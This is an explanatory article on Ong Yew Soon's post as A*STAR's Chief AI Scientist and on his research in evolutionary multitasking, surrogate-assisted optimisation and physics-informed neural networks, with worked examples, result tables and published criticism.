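# Ong Yew Soon as A*STAR's Chief Artificial Intelligence Scientist: the post and the research agenda

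## The post of Chief AI Scientist and Ong's path through it

Ong Yew Soon, who publishes as Yew-Soon Ong, is a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He works on machine learning and on optimisation, the search for the best option when there are too many to try one by one. He was also Chief Artificial Intelligence Scientist of the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) from 1 May 2019 until 2026. He is now Distinguished AI Fellow at A*STAR and Yidan Professor in Artificial Intelligence at NTU, with a joint professorship at the National Institute of Education, which trains Singapore's teachers. Many web pages, some from early 2026, still list his older titles.

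A*STAR describes itself as Singapore's lead public-sector research and development agency, bridging universities and industry. Its institutes, mostly on the Biopolis and Fusionopolis research campuses, cover the biomedical sciences, the physical sciences and engineering. A*STAR's *2025/26 At a Glance* lists 1,252 industry projects and S$836.77 million of industry spending. AI is one of the agency's many subjects, and both biomedical and engineering institutes work on it. A chief AI scientist there could be a manager who coordinates this work across institutes, or an expert whom the managers consult.

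### What the post involved

Ong stayed at NTU while serving as A*STAR's Chief AI Scientist. According to an older A*STAR profile, *Professor Ong Yew Soon*, he was also President's Chair Professor of Computer Science at the university, director of its Data Science and AI Research Centre, and co-director of two joint laboratories. NTU ran one with the telecoms company Singtel and the other with A*STAR's manufacturing institute, SIMTech, so Ong also had a working connection to the agency through the second laboratory.

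The profile gives the date of the appointment but not the post's duties, budget or reporting line, and no public terms of reference are known. The fullest account of the role is in A*STAR's *Clarivate's List of Highly Cited Researchers 2025*, a notice congratulating Ong on a citation ranking. The agency credits him with a "pivotal role" in shaping national AI research and with helping to establish the Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR), which A*STAR set up in 2022 for fundamental research. The notice also mentions "his researchers", which suggests that Ong led a group, but it doesn't give the group's size or source of funding.

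This is an employer praising a colleague, without naming any decision, programme or sum of money. The claim about CFAR is fairly specific and plausible. The claim about national research is harder to attribute to the A*STAR post, because Ong held other roles through which he could have shaped that research. A*STAR records that he also served as a scientific adviser to the National Research Foundation, a government research funder, on its digital economy initiative, and as a committee member of AI Singapore, the national AI programme.

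A*STAR's *12 Papers Accepted at AAAI-26*, a list from shortly before a large AI conference in January 2026, names Ivor Tsang as CFAR's director, Joey Zhou as deputy director, and Ong as Chief AI Scientist and "Advisor". Ong was still doing research, and he co-authored three of the twelve papers, the same number as Tsang. One is about rendering three-dimensional scenes, one about reconstructing soft objects from video, and one about a neural network that plans routes for vehicles.

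A*STAR gave the work of coordinating its AI research to its staff, though Ong may well have advised them, perhaps decisively. The agency's description of its AI research, written after CFAR opened, gives its Artificial Intelligence, Analytics & Informatics office a role in coordinating AI capabilities, strategy and talent. An A*STAR job advertisement for a senior assistant director of AI lists similar duties: identifying key research areas, convening programmes that serve Singapore's national AI strategy, and steering researchers towards the agency's objectives.

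On this evidence, the post was scientific and advisory. A claim that Ong set A*STAR's AI strategy would need support from minutes, budgets or colleagues' testimony.

### The change in 2026

A*STAR's current profile, *Prof Ong Yew Soon*, lists the old post as running from 2019 to 2026, without giving a month. Neither A*STAR nor NTU appears to have given a reason for the change. According to NTU, Ong's President's Chair there also ran from 2019 to 2026. The matching years suggest that a fixed term ran out, or that Ong renegotiated with both employers at once, more than a falling-out with either, but this is a guess from dates. The change may instead be related to A*STAR's merger of its two computing institutes into a new Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC), which began operations on 1 July 2026. A reorganisation would be a natural time to retire a title, though no known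 statement connects the two events.

There is no known successor either. A*STAR's organisation chart, in a version recent enough to include IAIC, doesn't list a Chief AI Scientist. This is weak evidence that the post has gone, because the chart covers senior executives and the heads of institutes and national centres, and an adviser with a university chair might never have been on it. A*STAR also lists Lawrence Carin, a machine-learning researcher, among IAIC's management, but it gives him no title, so the listing doesn't show that he replaced Ong. Tsang is on the same list as research director for CFAR, so the centre that Ong advised kept its head through the merger. The duties of a Distinguished AI Fellow at A*STAR are no clearer than those of the Chief AI Scientist.

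NTU announced the chair in AI in December 2024, in *New Professorship in AI established with S$6 million gift* (2024). The gift came from the Chen Yidan Foundation, the philanthropy of a co-founder of the Chinese internet company Tencent, and also supports curriculum development, research grants and a global education forum. According to NTU's *List of Professorships in Alphabetical Order (T–Z)*, the holder helps shape the university's programmes in AI and in the use of AI in education. It is unclear when Ong took up the chair, but by April 2025 he had set out his views on teaching in NTU's *Teaching That Matters* (2025). "Coding is not the goal – it's a tool," he said. He wanted students to learn the mathematics behind AI models and then see the effect of what they build, so his courses use industry projects and hackathons. He also wanted them to have their own moral sense, because the rules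 on AI will keep changing and graduates will have to act where the rules are unclear. These are general statements in a promotional feature, which gives no evidence on how students taught this way turn out.

### Engineering design as a search problem

Ong trained as an electrical engineer at NTU, then took a doctorate at the University of Southampton. He wrote his thesis, which NTU lists as "Artificial Intelligence in Complex Engineering Design", between 1999 and 2002 in a university partnership with British Aerospace and Rolls-Royce. By about 2002 he was working at NTU. From 2013 he led the data analytics and complex systems programme at the laboratory NTU shares with Rolls-Royce. His research funders have included Boeing, Honda's European research institute and A*STAR. He chaired NTU's school of computer science and engineering from 2016 until August 2018, according to A*STAR, or 2019,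 according to NTU.

Ong's doctoral subject explains much of his later research. An engineer can describe a wing or a turbine blade by a few dozen numbers, such as lengths, angles and thicknesses. To judge each set of numbers, the engineer has to simulate the air flowing over the part or the stresses inside it, and a detailed simulation can take hours. Often the simulator returns only a score, without showing how to change the numbers to improve it. Evolutionary algorithms suit such problems because they can work from the scores alone.

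An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies and recombines them, and retains the better ones. Take a design with just two numbers, x and y, and let its cost be (x − 3)² + (y − 5)². Anyone who can read the formula knows that the best design is (3, 5), with a cost of 0. The algorithm has no access to the formula and can only request the cost of one design at a time. Suppose it starts with four random designs:

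| Design | x | y | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 17 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 41 |

One generation then goes like this:

1. Selection: the algorithm picks A and B, which have the lowest costs, as parents.
2. Crossover: one child takes its x from A and its y from B, which makes (1, 5). The other child takes the reverse, (6, 4).
3. Mutation: a small random change turns (1, 5) into (2, 5), and another turns (6, 4) into (6, 3).
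4. Evaluation: the children cost 1 and 13.
5. Survival: out of the six designs the algorithm keeps the four with the lowest costs, which are (2, 5), A, B and (6, 3). C and D drop out.

After six evaluations, the best cost has fallen from 5 to 1 and the average from 18 to 7. This was partly luck, since mutation could as easily have turned the first child into (0, 5), at a cost of 9, leaving the best cost at 5. Over many generations, helpful changes accumulate because selection discards most of the bad ones. Practical algorithms also give weaker designs some chance of becoming parents, because otherwise the population tends to become uniform too early and settle on the nearest decent solution when a better one lies elsewhere. The search still isn't guaranteed to find the best design. When a simulator does indicate which way to move, methods that follow the slope usually need far fewer evaluations.

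The main difficulty in engineering is the number of evaluations. A run with 100 new designs in each of 200 generations needs 20,000 evaluations. If each one were an hour-long simulation, running them one after another would take more than two years.

### Surrogate models and memetic computation

A surrogate model is a fast approximation that stands in for a slow simulation during a search. The engineer simulates a modest number of designs, fits a curve or a statistical model to the results, and runs the evolutionary algorithm on the fitted model, which can evaluate a design in a fraction of a second. The engineer then simulates only the designs that score best on the model, adds the results to the data, refits the model, and repeats the cycle until time or money runs out.

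A search that relies on a surrogate can go wrong because it favours the designs with the lowest predicted cost, and those may be where the surrogate is least accurate. Suppose a design is described by a single number, and simulations at 0, 2 and 4 gave costs of 9, 1 and 1. The parabola through those three points is (x − 3)², so the surrogate predicts a cost of 0 at 3. The engineer simulates that design and gets a cost of 4, higher than at either neighbour, because a vibration sets in there that none of the other three designs had. The simulation found no better design, but its result corrects the surrogate for the next round. Some surrogates, such as Gaussian processes, also estimate their own uncertainty, so the algorithm can send a few simulations to regions where uncertainty is high. Another precaution is to trust a surrogate only near designs that have already been simulated.

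None of this helps much when the design has many variables. Trying every combination of three values per variable takes 9 simulations for two variables and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Nobody samples that thoroughly, and a few hundred simulations cover a real design space so thinly that much of a surrogate is guesswork.

Memetic computation tackles the same problem differently, by getting more out of each candidate. The name comes from *meme*, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for an idea or habit that spreads by imitation as genes spread by inheritance. A simple memetic algorithm improves each new candidate individually before it competes with the rest. Starting from the child (2, 5) in the example above, the algorithm would test the designs one step away in each direction. One of them is (3, 5), the optimum, which mutation alone might have taken many generations to find. The algorithm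 can then write the improved numbers back into the population, which researchers call Lamarckian learning, after the old theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. In the Baldwinian alternative, the design keeps its original numbers but is given the improved score.

Local improvement also uses evaluations, up to four for one step by one child in this tiny problem. A memetic algorithm therefore needs rules for choosing which candidates to improve, which method to use and when to stop. Surrogates help a good deal because the local search can run on a fast, approximate model fitted around the candidate, with one real simulation at the end to check the result. The combination is an obvious choice for someone from aerospace design, and memetic computation became the work that established Ong's reputation. A*STAR says it is why the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers,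 the field's main professional body, elected him a Fellow.

In the wider sense of the term, a meme is any piece of problem-solving knowledge that a program can store and reuse, such as a rule for local improvement, a fitted model, or a pattern that good solutions share. This knowledge can also be used on other problems. In transfer optimisation, an engineer who optimised a turbine blade last year could start this year's search for a new blade from the earlier results. In evolutionary multitasking, a single evolutionary search could work on both blades at once and pass useful results between the two tasks.

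## Evolutionary multitasking: solving several problems in one search

*Evolutionary Multitask Optimization*, a survey by Osaba, Martinez and Del Ser (2021), distinguishes three forms of transfer optimisation. Sequential transfer uses results from problems that are already solved, as when the design of a new turbine blade starts from last year's results. Multitasking solves several problems at the same time and shares information between them during the search. Multiform optimisation works on several formulations of a single problem at once.

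Ong's main contribution is to evolutionary multitasking. In 2016 he, Abhishek Gupta and Liang Feng published the multifactorial evolutionary algorithm (MFEA), which evolves one population to solve several problems, or tasks, at once. It is called multifactorial because each task is seen as another factor acting on the population.

### How the multifactorial algorithm works

Da, Ong and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary Multitasking for Single-objective Continuous Optimization*, describe the algorithm as follows:

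1. Shared encoding: every candidate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. To evaluate it on a task, the algorithm stretches each number to that task's own range, so that 0 becomes the lowest allowed value and 1 the highest. The list is as long as the largest task needs, and a smaller task can simply read the first part.
2. Skill factor: each candidate belongs to one task, its "skill factor". The algorithm deals out the tasks evenly at the start and evaluates each candidate only on its own task, because evaluating everything on everything would multiply the cost.
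3. Factorial rank and scalar fitness: a cost in kilograms and a cost in seconds aren't comparable, so the algorithm ranks the candidates within each task and gives each a fitness of 1/rank. The best candidate on any task scores 1, the next 1/2, and so on.
4. Crossover: two parents with the same task can always recombine. Parents with different tasks do so only with a fixed probability, 0.3 in the 2017 tests, and otherwise each produces a mutated copy of itself.
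5. Inheritance: a child of parents from different tasks takes the task of one of them at random.
6. Selection: parents and children compete in a single pool, and those with the highest fitness survive.

Suppose task 1 is to minimise x² for x between −100 and 100, and task 2 is to minimise (x − 5)² for x between −50 and 50. A shared value y then means x = −100 + 200y on task 1 and x = −50 + 100y on task 2. Take a population of four:

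| Candidate | y | Task | x | Cost | Rank | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 1 | −20 | 400 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0.20 | 1 | −60 | 3,600 | 2 | 1/2 |
| R | 0.70 | 2 | 20 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0.90 | 2 | 40 | 1,225 | 2 | 1/2 |

P and R recombine, and their child lands halfway between them at y = 0.55. (The usual crossover operator blends the parents at random, and the midpoint is one possible result.) On task 1, this corresponds to x = 10 and an objective value of 100, against 400 for P, where lower is better. On task 2, it corresponds to x = 5, the optimum, with an objective value of 0 against 225 for R. The child is therefore an improvement whichever task it inherits. If it inherits task 2, it ranks first there, R falls to second and S to third, and S drops out of the population. Task 2 has then gained from P, which the algorithm never evaluated on that task. This works because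 the two optima are close together on the shared scale, at 0.50 and 0.55.

### Negative transfer and MFEA-II

If the optimum of task 2 moves to x = 45, which is 0.95 on the shared scale, the same child has an objective value of 1,600 on task 2, worse than its parent R's 625. This is negative transfer, in which sharing makes the result on a task worse than the task's own material would have. The child would still help task 1, where its objective value is still 100, so the same exchange can benefit one task and harm the other.

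Selection limits the damage. S now has an objective value of 25, the best on task 2, so the child would rank third and be dropped. But its evaluation is still wasted, and a steady flow of unsuitable material can pull a whole population to the wrong place. *MToP* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2023), a paper Ong co-authored on a benchmarking platform, gives an example with two 50-variable tasks whose optima differ in only ten variables, by 0.0005 on the shared scale. A multi-objective version of MFEA solved one task but got stuck on the other, with the second population clustered near the first task's solution. Another algorithm, which shifted and rescaled each solution to fit the mean and spread of the receiving population before transferring it, solved both. Transfer between closely related tasks can therefore also do harm when the search needs precision.

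MFEA uses the same mating probability for every pair of tasks from start to finish. Its successor, MFEA-II, which Ong and three colleagues published in 2020, adjusts the amount of sharing during the search. Gupta, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Half a Dozen Real-World Applications of Evolutionary Multitasking, and More*, a review that Ong co-wrote, explain the principle with probability distributions. Let p_j(x) describe where on the shared scale the population for task j is currently searching. New candidates for task i then come from the mixture

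Σ_j w_ij p_j(x), where every w_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_ij = 1 for each task i.

With two tasks, w_21 = 0.3 means 30% of new candidates for task 2 come from the region where task 1 is searching. The algorithm raises w_21 if these candidates do well on task 2 and lowers it towards zero if they do badly. In the example, w_21 should rise when the optimum of task 2 is at 0.55 and fall when it is at 0.95. Once every distribution has shrunk to its own task's optimum, the ideal weight on other tasks is zero, because their candidates can no longer improve the search.

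The weights are hard to estimate because the algorithm has to learn them from the same search they are supposed to guide. In their survey, Osaba and colleagues doubt that such estimates prevent harmful sharing early on, when the algorithm has seen few good solutions. In *Learning to Transfer for Evolutionary Multitasking*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that existing rules for sharing adapted poorly to new sets of tasks. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, to decide in each generation how much to transfer and how. Their team included Feng, who co-wrote the original algorithm, so at least one of its creators also saw problems with the transfer rules.

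### The 2017 benchmark

Da and colleagues built nine pairs of tasks from seven standard test functions, mostly with 50 variables. They varied whether the two optima coincide on the shared scale in all variables, in some, or in none. They also varied how similar the rankings of candidates are on the two tasks. To measure this, they ranked a million random points by objective value on each task and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that any step that improves one task also improves the other. They classed correlations of 0.8 or more as high and those below 0.2 as low.

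MFEA was then compared with a single-task evolutionary algorithm that used the same operators and population size of 100. Each approach had 100,000 evaluations per pair of tasks. The table gives average final objective values over 20 runs, with MFEA's first. Lower is better, and the minimum of every function is 0.

| Pair (task 1, task 2) | Shared optimum | Rank correlation | Task 1: MFEA / single | Task 2: MFEA / single |
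|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank, Rastrigin | all variables | 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.91 | 195 / 410 |
| Ackley, Rastrigin | all variables | 0.23 | 4.4 / 5.3 | 228 / 441 |
| Ackley, Schwefel | all variables | 0.00 | 20.2 / 21.2 | 3,700 / 4,119 |
| Rastrigin, Sphere | some | 0.87 | 614 / 445 | 10 / 84 |
| Ackley, Rosenbrock | some | 0.22 | 3.5 / 5.1 | 703 / 23,957 |
| Ackley, Weierstrass | some | 0.07 | 20.0 / 5.0 | 19.4 / 13.2 |
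| Rosenbrock, Rastrigin | none | 0.94 | 1,008 / 24,251 | 288 / 448 |
| Griewank, Weierstrass | none | 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.91 | 27 / 37 |
| Rastrigin, Schwefel | none | 0.00 | 651 / 438 | 3,616 / 4,140 |

MFEA won seven of the nine pairs on a score that combines both tasks, but it did worse on four of the 18 individual tasks. Da and colleagues attribute the two lost pairs to low correlation, but this can't be the whole explanation. Ackley and Schwefel have the lowest correlation of all the pairs, yet MFEA won that pair, though by modest margins. Ackley and Weierstrass have the same optimum in the 25 variables they share, yet MFEA lost on both tasks.

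The benchmark is also less varied than its labels suggest, because "no overlap" only means that the optima aren't identical. On the shared scale, Rosenbrock's optimum is at 0.51 in every variable, and its partner Rastrigin's is at 0.50. For Griewank and Weierstrass, the values are 0.55 and 0.50. In eight of the nine pairs, the two optima differ by at most a tenth of the range in every shared variable. The exception is Rastrigin and Schwefel, at 0.50 and 0.92, and MFEA lost on that pair.

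### Applications

The 2021 review covers applications in six areas. Gupta and Ong both listed A*STAR as an affiliation, and Gupta gave an address at its SIMTech institute, so the agency was directly involved in this research.

One application is feature selection, which means choosing which columns of a dataset a predictive model should use. Researchers drew smaller datasets from a large one and searched on all of them together, so that results from the small ones, which took less computation, guided the search on the large one. According to Gupta and colleagues, this was over 40% faster in some cases, though they don't describe the method they compared it with.

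Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits data. A single-task algorithm fitted 240 months of US diesel prices with an error of 0.534. The multitask version reached 0.478, about 10% lower, when it also fitted a thinned-out copy of the same series, and 0.494 when the second series was carbon dioxide measurements from northern Canada. It is odd that atmospheric data helped with diesel prices, but both series rose over the long run, so the formulas may have had a trend in common. The second task may also simply have kept the search varied.

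In another test, a neural network had to balance two poles on a moving cart, which gets harder as the poles get closer in length. A single-task algorithm with the same operators as MFEA-II succeeded in 27% of runs at the easiest setting and never at the two harder ones. MFEA-II, working on all three settings together, succeeded in 47%, 37% and 17% of runs, from easiest to hardest. When it worked on only the two harder settings, its success rate at the hardest rose to 27%, so adding tasks doesn't always help.

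Engineers would probably find the moulding of a composite disc the most convincing example. Two manufacturing processes for the same disc share three settings: the pressure and temperature of the resin, and the temperature of the mould. For one process, the multitask search needed about 1,000 simulations to reach the quality that NSGA-II, a standard single-task algorithm, reached after 2,000. The simulations are slow, so this saving would matter to a manufacturer, who might want to compare both processes before choosing one.

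Some tasks have no obvious variables in common. For three types of car body, researchers trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a shape into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the shape from them. They then searched over those numbers. Gupta and colleagues report up to 39% less drag than a single-task search achieved with the same amount of computation. In their survey, Osaba and colleagues propose training a generative model on good solutions to related tasks during the search. The model would produce new candidates, replacing some or all of the crossover. The mixture in MFEA-II is already a simple model of this kind.

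### The critics' case

The main critique, also titled *Evolutionary Multitask Optimization* (Osaba, Del Ser and Suganthan, 2021), questions whether anyone needs multitasking, whether its methods are new, and whether the experiments are fair. The three researchers are not hostile to the field. Two of them co-wrote the survey, the third had an affiliation at NTU, and they call MFEA and MFEA-II arguably the field's most influential works.

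They question the need for multitasking because practical problems usually arrive one after another. Solving two together may mean delaying the first until the second arrives. Companies may also refuse to pool delivery routes or production schedules. Osaba and colleagues think it more sensible to keep an archive of old solutions and start each new search from the most similar ones, which is called sequential transfer. The objection about timing doesn't apply to the feature-selection work, because the researchers made the extra tasks themselves. But a version of a problem that takes less computation can also serve as a surrogate model in an ordinary search, so multitasking would have to outperform that method too.

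They argue that some multitasking methods are renamed versions of older techniques, such as archives of past solutions or separate populations that exchange members.

The most serious criticism concerns the experiments. Researchers often compare a multitask algorithm with the same algorithm minus the sharing, as in the 2017 benchmark. This measures the effect of sharing well, but it doesn't show that the multitask algorithm is worth using, because a better single-task algorithm may beat both. The critics cite a study of 14 test problems with many local or global optima. Sharing helped when the best solutions were related, but specialised single-task algorithms outperformed every multitask method tested.

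In one robotics example, the apparent advantage of multitasking depends on the algorithm it is compared with. Gupta and colleagues report that multitasking trained a simulated robot arm more successfully, and with less computation, than a single-task reinforcement-learning algorithm. The critics, discussing what appears to be the same study, point out that other multitask reinforcement-learning methods came close to the same success rate with far less computation. Both accounts can be accurate, but someone choosing a method needs the comparison with other multitask methods.

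Ong's group has published no known point-by-point reply to the critique, which came out after the applications review. The MToP platform partly addresses it. Li and colleagues provide over 50 multitask and over 50 single-task algorithms, along with public data from their runs, so anyone can now make the comparisons the critics asked for. The platform does less to address the criticism of artificial tests, since most of its 200 or more problems are synthetic. The five algorithms it recommends for the 2017 type of single-objective problem include a later variant of MFEA, but not the original MFEA or MFEA-II.

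### Transfer or diversity

A second task might help by supplying useful pieces of solutions, or just by keeping the population varied so that the search doesn't settle on a solution too early. If it only adds variety, there may be simpler ways to get the same benefit.

Gupta and Ong (2016), in *Genetic Transfer or Population Diversification?*, used Sudoku puzzles to test whether multitasking helps by transferring genetic material between problems or by keeping the population diverse. They ran one puzzle alone, with an exact copy of itself, with a puzzle that had different clues but a nearly identical solution, and with an unrelated puzzle. The pair with similar solutions converged fastest even though its population's diversity fell quickly to zero, so diversity can't explain that result. The exact copy did much worse because it added no new clues. The unrelated puzzle kept diversity high,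 which helped for roughly the first 18,000 evaluations and then hindered the search.

Gupta and Ong concluded that transfer is the key ingredient. The experiment shows that transfer can work, but under very favourable conditions. When two puzzles have the same solution, the clues of one are correct answers to the other. Few engineering problems can be paired with another that has the same solution. The unrelated puzzle may be closer to the usual case, and there the early gain coincided with high diversity.

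Ten years later, Ong and three researchers at Adelaide University tried multitasking on a much stronger algorithm, EAX (edge assembly crossover), in *Insights from Multi-Tasking the EAX Algorithm for the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (Wigney, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. EAX is among the best evolutionary methods for it, so it provides the kind of comparison the critics wanted. The team compared separate EAX runs with a shared search on two to ten maps, using the same total computing budget for each approach, and focused on maps of 1,000 cities.

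The shared search did best when the total population for all the maps was the size EAX normally uses for one map, and it ran for correspondingly more generations. On nine maps with clustered cities, its tours were 0.89% shorter than EAX's after the same amount of computation as 50 EAX generations per map. The lead shrank to 0.14% after the equivalent of 100 generations and was gone by about 200. EAX typically finished after 137 generations.

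Wigney and colleagues put the early saving at 60% to 90% of the computing. But many of their comparisons are with EAX stopped at the same point, and a lead there doesn't mean that the shared search had matched EAX's final tours. With two maps, it had matched them by generation 50. They also report final tours 2% to 3% shorter than EAX's with two maps, which is hard to reconcile with their own remark that leading algorithms differ by less than 1% at this size. In the basic version, the advantage disappears with four maps.

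Switching off the sharing after an initial phase cut computing by 85% on ten clustered maps compared with separate EAX runs, and the final tours were only 0.06% longer. Copying whole tours from one map to another failed. Even with the best matching of cities, a copied tour was about 1.6 times as long as a good tour made for the map, and EAX found shorter tours than the copied one within 20 generations.

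The team credits the early gain to greater diversity, a different emphasis from the 2016 paper's. Their measurements support the diversity explanation, since the shared population contained a wider variety of connections between cities at equal tour length. Clustered maps gained more than evenly spread ones, so some useful structure may also have passed between maps.

Population size is another possible explanation. Ten maps sharing 100 tours have only ten tours each, and small populations tend to improve quickly and then stall, with or without multitasking. When the team instead gave each map a full-sized population, the shared search fell behind EAX, by up to 0.9% with two maps of clustered cities and 2.1% with nine, and caught up only late in the run. The team attributes the lag to unsuitable parents from other maps. But if sharing slowed the search at full population size, much of the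 early lead in the other setting may have come from the small populations. Running EAX on each map separately, with the same small population and no sharing, would help test this.

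## AI for science: neural networks that must obey physical equations

The slow simulations used in Ong's early work on engineering design solve differential equations. These equations relate a quantity such as temperature or air speed to its rate of change in space and time. A standard numerical solver usually divides the space into a grid and calculates the quantity at each grid point. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position and a time as input and outputs the quantity at that position and time. Training adjusts the network until its output satisfies the equation. The idea dates from the 1990s, but the name and the current form come from a 2019 paper by Maziar Raissi and two colleagues.

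Three papers on training these networks list Jian Cheng Wong, of both A*STAR's Institute of High Performance Computing and NTU, as first author and Ong as last author. A*STAR's own staff therefore did much of this research.

### How training can settle near a false solution

Take the equation u″ + π²u = 0 for x between 0 and 1/2, with the boundary conditions u(0) = 0 and u(1/2) = 1. Its solution is u = sin(πx). A PINN's training uses only the equation and the conditions, and tries to reduce this loss:

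L = (1/m) Σ (u″(xᵢ) + π²u(xᵢ))² + λ[u(0)² + (u(1/2) − 1)²]

The first term of the training loss is the mean squared violation of the equation at m sample points. The second is the squared error on the boundary conditions, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. If there are measurements, the researcher adds the mean squared error on those too.

A network that outputs zero everywhere satisfies the equation exactly and fails only one boundary condition, at x = 1/2. The table compares it with other outputs when λ = 1:

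| Output | Violation of the equation | Boundary error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.06x | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 2x | 32.5 | 0 | 32.5 |
| sin(πx) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The line 0.06x is about the best straight line through the origin, so while the network's output is still nearly straight, moving it away from zero helps very little. Raising λ to 100 shifts the best line to about 1.5x, which reaches 0.75 at the boundary but badly violates the equation.

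In principle, a network that outputs zero everywhere can still reach the right curve. Every function A sin(πx) satisfies the equation, so the loss would fall steadily if A rose from 0 to 1. But training changes the network's weights, and adjusting those may not easily produce the right curve.

Wong, Ooi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Sinusoidal Spaces with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, showed that a standard PINN tends to start with this unhelpful flat output. With a common method of setting the initial random weights, the output gets flatter as the network gets wider. Their bound implies a typical slope of at most about 0.2 for layers of 100 neurons, whereas sin(πx) has a slope of about 3.1 at x = 0. Their proof covers equations made up only of derivatives, which any constant output satisfies. The example differs because its π²u term rules out every constant except zero.

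They also trained a standard PINN on the convection-diffusion equation, which describes, for instance, how heat spreads while a flow carries it along. As they changed λ, the output went from a flat line to a slope, and neither was close to the true solution.

### Starting from sine waves

The remedy in the sinusoidal paper is to make the first layer compute sin(2π(wx + b)), where the initial weights w are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A larger σ gives steeper initial outputs and higher frequencies. In the worked example, a single neuron with w = 1/2 and b = 0 computes sin(πx), which is already the solution.

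The team compared this network with standard PINNs after equal training, usually 100,000 or 200,000 iterations, so the results measure accuracy, not running time. On a wave equation, the mean squared error fell from 0.02 to 0.00026 with default settings, and to below 10⁻¹⁰ after tuning. On the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibrations, it fell from 0.056 to 0.000024, and to about 10⁻¹⁰ after tuning. Tuning meant trying 25 values each of σ and λ, which requires more computation.

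These two tests favour the method because their exact solutions are built from sines and cosines. On the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow-water waves, where one wave breaks up into several, the error stayed at about 0.01 even after tuning. Sine inputs also helped with convection-diffusion and the flow in a box under a moving lid, so the benefit isn't limited to wave-like solutions.

The paper also covers inverse problems, where the goal is to find an unknown constant in the equation from measurements. From 200 observations of a wave with a true speed of 2, a standard PINN estimated 1.999 on average. The sinusoidal version estimated the speed more accurately and reconstructed the wave with an error about 20,000 times smaller.

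Ong's NTU page lists a "2027" Outstanding Paper Award from *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* for work in "Physics Informed Machine Learning", without naming the paper. It may be the sinusoidal paper, which appeared in that journal in 2022 and fits the description, but no known announcement confirms this. The date may refer to the next award ceremony, since the award presented in June 2026 went to a paper on a different subject, a network architecture called SpinalNet, according to the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026).

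### Evolving the weights

Another remedy is to replace gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss, with evolutionary search. *Can Transfer Neuroevolution Tractably Solve Your Differential Equations?* (Wong, Gupta and Ong, 2021) describes an algorithm that keeps a normal distribution over the network's weights. In each generation, the algorithm draws 20 or 30 sets of weights, calculates their losses, and shifts the distribution towards those with lower losses. It can also draw some sets from a distribution saved from a related equation, and it adjusts their share much as MFEA-II does between tasks.

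The team compared evolutionary search with ADAM, a widely used form of gradient descent. On the convection-diffusion equation with a flow speed of 8, the worst evolutionary run without transfer had a mean squared error of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.23 for the worst ADAM run. Transfer, which meant starting from the solution for a flow speed of 7.5, made the search faster still, but it requires solving that equation first. The team also tested projectile motion and three equations for travelling waves. They gave each method the same number of loss evaluations, 200,000 or 300,000, but the running times may have differed.

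The networks had only 45 to 72 weights. The algorithm tracks how every pair of weights varies together, which takes about 2,000 numbers for 45 weights and 100 million for 10,000 weights. Wong, Gupta and Ong concede that evolution starts to lose its advantage over ADAM on more complex equations.

### Baldwinian evolution

Wong, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, avoid the problem of size by using evolution to choose only a few dozen numbers. The network's hidden weights are random, and evolution sets the mean and spread of their distributions (up to 36 numbers in the basic design), along with a setting that stabilises the later calculation. The network learns its output weights, 900 in most tests, afresh for each equation.

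For a linear equation, this learning takes a single calculation. The output is u(x) = Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ(x), where fⱼ is the output of hidden neuron j and wⱼ is its output weight. In the worked example, the requirements are:

- Σⱼ wⱼ(fⱼ″(xᵢ) + π²fⱼ(xᵢ)) = 0 at every sample point xᵢ
- Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ(0) = 0
- Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ(1/2) = 1

The hidden neurons are fixed, so these are ordinary linear equations in the output weights, and the computer finds the best fit by least squares. The network doesn't descend gradually from a flat start, so it can't get stuck near zero. It can still give a poor answer if its hidden neurons don't combine into the right curve, and evolution has to find settings that prevent this. For nonlinear equations, the method fills in part of each nonlinear term from its previous estimate, solves the resulting linear problem, and repeats, usually 5 to 15 times.

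During evolution, the algorithm tests each candidate group of settings by solving a batch of training equations in this way. It scores the results but passes on only the settings, not the output weights, which makes the method Baldwinian. The score also depends on known solutions to the training equations, though solving a new equation requires no such data. The team took most of these solutions from formulas but needed a high-resolution numerical solver for two of the eleven problems.

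The table gives average results on equations the team hadn't used in training. Evolution ran on two graphics processors, and the later solving ran on one.

| Problem | Evolution, done once | Time per new equation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection-diffusion | 250 s | 0.005 s | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Family of linear equations | 10,830 s | 0.12 s | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Projectile with air resistance | 1,600 s | 0.04 s | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
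| Burgers' equation (simplified fluid flow) | 5,240 s | 1.96 s | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Diffusion-reaction | 640 s | 0.58 s | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

For the nonlinear equations, Wong and colleagues compared the Baldwinian network with other PINNs trained to adapt to new equations. On diffusion-reaction problems, the Baldwinian network took 0.58 seconds per equation and had a relative error of 0.00013, while one of the other PINNs took 280 seconds and had an error of 0.0081. The figures for the other PINNs come from another group's paper, and the times cover only part of their computation, so the comparison understates the Baldwinian network's speed advantage. However, only the Baldwinian network had known solutions to learn from in advance.

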